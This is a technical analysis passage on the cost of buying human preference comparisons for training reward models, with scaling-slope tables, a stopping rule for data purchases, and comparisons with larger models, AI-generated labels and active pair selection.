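If accuracy rises by g points with each doubling of the data, one more point takes 1/g doublings. The team must therefore multiply its dataset by

2^(1/g)

The table applies this to the slopes from the early studies. The last three columns show how many new comparisons it takes to gain one more point of accuracy from each starting size.

| Slope | Points per doubling | Multiply data by | From 10,000 | From 80,000 | From 1.4 million |
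|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 1.8 | 1.47 | 4,700 | 37,600 | 658,000 |
| Summaries | 1.1 | 1.88 | 8,800 | 70,200 | 1.23 million |
| Anthropic, natural logarithm | 1.04 | 1.95 | 9,500 | 75,800 | 1.33 million |
| Anthropic, base 10 | 0.45 | 4.64 | 36,400 | 291,000 | 5.10 million |

With the natural logarithm, which is almost certainly the right reading, the Anthropic slope gives these costs:

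| Comparisons already collected | At $0.67 | At $1 | At $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $6,300 | $9,500 | $95,000 |
| 80,000 | $51,000 | $76,000 | $758,000 |
| 1.4 million | $889,000 | $1.3 million | $13.3 million |

On this slope, one more point of accuracy always costs about 95% of what the whole existing dataset would cost at the same price. The WebGPT slope would halve every figure, but WebGPT's comparisons were slow to make, and going from 10,000 to 14,700 of them would take almost 800 hours of labeling.

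The bottom row is too uncertain to use as a budget because it extrapolates far beyond the fitted data. None of the three studies trained on more than about 91,000 comparisons. The middle row also ends outside that range, at about 156,000. If accuracy instead follows the earlier bending curve, which levels off at 76%, gaining one more point from 80,000 comparisons takes about 152,000 more, twice as many as the straight line predicts. From 1.4 million, it takes about 24 million more. At $1 per comparison, the next point would then cost a company with Meta's dataset $24 million instead of $1.3 million.

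### When to stop buying

On a log-linear curve, the next comparison adds b/D points, where D is the number of comparisons and b is the number of points gained per unit of ln D. If a point is worth V dollars to the team, that comparison is worth bV/D, and it costs p. The team should keep buying while bV/D is greater than p, which means until

D = bV/p

Here D is the whole dataset, including comparisons the team already owns.

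Suppose a team has 80,000 comparisons and values each additional point of accuracy at $200,000. With the Anthropic slope (b = 1.5) and a price of $1 per comparison, the team should stop at 1.5 × 200,000 / 1 = 300,000 comparisons. The extra 220,000 comparisons cost $220,000 and add 1.5 × ln(300,000/80,000) ≈ 2 points, worth nearly $400,000. After that, another point would cost $284,000, more than the $200,000 the team thinks it is worth.

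If each comparison costs $10, the rule gives a total of 30,000. The team already has 80,000, so it should not buy more. The next comparison would be worth $3.75 (1.5 × 200,000 / 80,000).

The stopping point also depends on the slope. At $1 per comparison, the team would stop at 519,000 comparisons with the WebGPT slope, at 130,000 with the base-10 reading of the Anthropic formula, and at about 175,000 on the bending curve. If the curve bends but the team trusts the straight line and buys 300,000, the last 125,000 would cost $125,000 and bring in about $88,000. That loss is tolerable, and the team can avoid most of it by buying in batches and measuring the slope again after each one.

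Multiplying both sides of the rule by p gives pD = bV, so the ideal total budget is the same at any price, if the team buys all its comparisons at that price. If the price halves, the team should buy twice as many comparisons.

The rule also gives the minimum value a company must place on a point of accuracy to justify its spending. If Meta spent $25 million and its slope was 1.5, its last comparison was worth buying only if a point was worth at least $25 million / 1.5, or about $17 million. With the $8 million figure, the minimum is about $5 million. But Meta was paying for fresher comparisons as well as a larger dataset.

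### Paying for a larger reward model instead

In the Anthropic formula, accuracy rises 0.7 points for each unit of ln P, where P is the number of parameters. One more point would therefore require a model about 4.2 times as large (e^(1/0.7)). An increase from 12.5 billion to 52 billion parameters would be about that large and stay within the sizes Anthropic tested. One more point would require 1.5 times as many parameters on the summary data and, based on WebGPT's slope, 5.7 times as many on WebGPT.

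None of the papers reports the cost of training a reward model, but we can estimate it roughly. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A training set of 80,000 comparisons, with two responses each, has 160 million tokens if each response and its prompt total 1,000 tokens. If a GPU performs 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, one pass through this data costs about $25 for the smaller model and $104 for the larger. Even with ten trial runs at each size, the larger model would cost less than $1,000 more to train. Gaining the same point of accuracy from new comparisons would cost $76,000 at $1 each.

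Serving the model can cost more than training it. Scoring takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a million responses cost roughly $52 to score with the smaller model and $217 with the larger. At an extra $165 per million, the larger model's added serving cost would equal the price of the comparisons after about 460 million responses. Real systems waste time and memory, and if that made the true cost ten times higher, the break-even point would be 46 million responses.

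Scoring 46 million responses is still far more than one training run needs. Stiennon and colleagues trained each of their main policies on a million responses. Their 6.7-billion-parameter run took about 320 GPU-days, including the time to generate the responses and train the policy. A team that uses its reward model only for training should therefore usually try a larger reward model before buying another 76,000 comparisons. A company that scores 16 candidate responses for every user request would reach 46 million after fewer than three million requests, and might prefer to buy the comparisons.

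A team can use a larger model only if it has one to start from, and it cannot keep quadrupling the model's size. The gains from size and data add together in the Anthropic formula, so a team can also increase both.

### AI labels at a tenth or a hundredth of the price

Lee and colleagues tested whether cheap labels from a language model can replace human labels. They had PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, relabel pairs that humans had already labeled. They then trained one reward model on each set of labels, tested both on held-out human judgments, and used each to train a policy.

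| Task | Accuracy with human labels | Accuracy with AI labels | How the AI-label policy did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | Preferred to the human-label policy 50% of the time |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | Preferred to the human-label policy 52% of the time |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 88% of responses harmless, against 76% |

The reward models trained on AI labels were 2.4 to 8.2 points less accurate than those trained on human labels. If accuracy rose at the Anthropic slope, gaining 8.2 points would take about 240 times as many comparisons. Yet people comparing the two helpful-dialogue policies had no clear preference, and the AI-label policy did better on harmlessness.

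Those 8.2 points seem to have barely improved the policy. Lee and colleagues note that the human training labels came from the same source as the test labels, so some of the extra accuracy may reflect those labelers' habits. They also found that a simpler prompt for the AI judge produced a more accurate reward model for summaries (77.9% against 74.2%) but a worse policy. A team could therefore spend far too much if it sets V by assuming that every point improves its product.

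At the 2023 estimates, labeling the 92,000 summary pairs would cost about $62,000 with people and $5,500 with a language model. At less than $0.01 per label, the language model would cost less than $920. Lambert expects the gap to widen, because people's wages stay roughly constant while AI judges get better for the same money.

But cheap labels are useful only if their errors are tolerable. AI labels are not as good as human ones, and collecting more of them does not remove a judge's consistent biases. If they were as good, a hundredfold lower price would buy a hundred times as many labels and add 6.9 points on the Anthropic slope. Very cheap judges can be even worse. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the smallest PaLM 2 model chose whichever was in the same position 56% of the time, compared with 18% for the largest. Even so, people preferred the policy trained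 on the small model's labels to the starting policy 68% of the time, close to the 71% for the large model's.

AI labels may also add little for a team that already has human ones. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both human and AI labels for the summaries, the policy trained with it beat the starting policy 71% of the time, against 74% with human labels alone. The difference was not statistically significant. They suggest that other ways of combining the labels might work better.

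A team can also skip the reward model and have a language model score each response during training. In the same study, people preferred the resulting policies to the starting policy 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue, at least as good as the results with a reward model. However, the team then pays to score every response in every run. At $0.01 each, a million responses would cost $10,000, so a team that trains many policies may still save money by labeling pairs once and training a reward model on them.

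### Fewer labels, chosen better

If choosing pairs well makes each comparison worth s random ones, the same budget buys the equivalent of s times as much data and adds b·ln s points. On the Anthropic slope, an s of 2 adds about 1 point, 5 adds 2.4, and 10 adds 3.5. In most research on active selection, the claimed savings are two- to fivefold, so a cautious team might plan on an s of 2.

With 80,000 comparisons at $1 each, that factor is worth about as much as another $80,000 of random labels. The method's cost is mostly engineering and computing time. A small team buying 5,000 labels at $1 each would save too little to pay an engineer for the work. A team buying 80,000 labels at $10 each could save hundreds of thousands of dollars.

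By the same calculation, a $10 comparison from an expert is worth buying only if it improves the reward model at least as much as ten $1 comparisons from crowdworkers. Paying three people to judge every pair leaves a third as many pairs for the same money, which would lower accuracy by 1.65 points on the Anthropic slope. The cleaner labels have to make up for that loss. More expensive labels may well be worth the money on hard medical or programming questions, where crowdworkers might be guessing.

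### Costs the price leaves out

Recruiting and checking labelers can add a good deal to these prices. Nakano and colleagues paid each candidate for a trial of a few hours and checked the work by hand. They also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and had every labeler do the same ones. If all 56 contractors did so, their work on these shared comparisons took over 900 hours, about a quarter as long as making the 21,548 comparisons in the dataset.

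Stiennon and colleagues drew 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool to compare labelers. Most of those labels repeat pairs that someone else has judged, so each new pair costs up to 11% more at a 10% share and up to 25% more at a 20% share. The price per comparison also leaves out the time the researchers spent building their own labeling website, holding office hours and discussing disagreements with labelers on video calls.

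*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical smaller vendor contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Vendors often discount the first batches, so a trial can make later data look cheaper than it will be. Teams also expect to discard more of the early batches because they are still correcting the instructions. At $1 to $10 per comparison, the contract would buy 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons. Based on the Anthropic slope, a team that already has 80,000 would gain 0.7 to 3 points of accuracy, or 0.5 to 2.5 points if it discards 30% of the new data.

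Comparisons can also become less useful as the policy changes. Suppose a team has 160,000 comparisons, and half no longer help because they concern responses its current model would never write. On the Anthropic slope, the reward model loses about a point of accuracy. Replacing them at $1 each costs $80,000 and only restores the lost accuracy. In the stopping rule, V should therefore be the value of a point over the time the comparisons stay useful. If that is six months instead of a year, V halves, and so does the number of comparisons worth buying.

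The rule also works only if a team can stop buying once the next comparison isn't worth its price. According to Lambert, vendors schedule their workforces weeks or months ahead, and a team whose model isn't improving may have to keep collecting data until the contract ends. So a buyer unsure of its slope should try to negotiate a smaller first order, even at a higher price per comparison, and measure the gain before committing to the rest.
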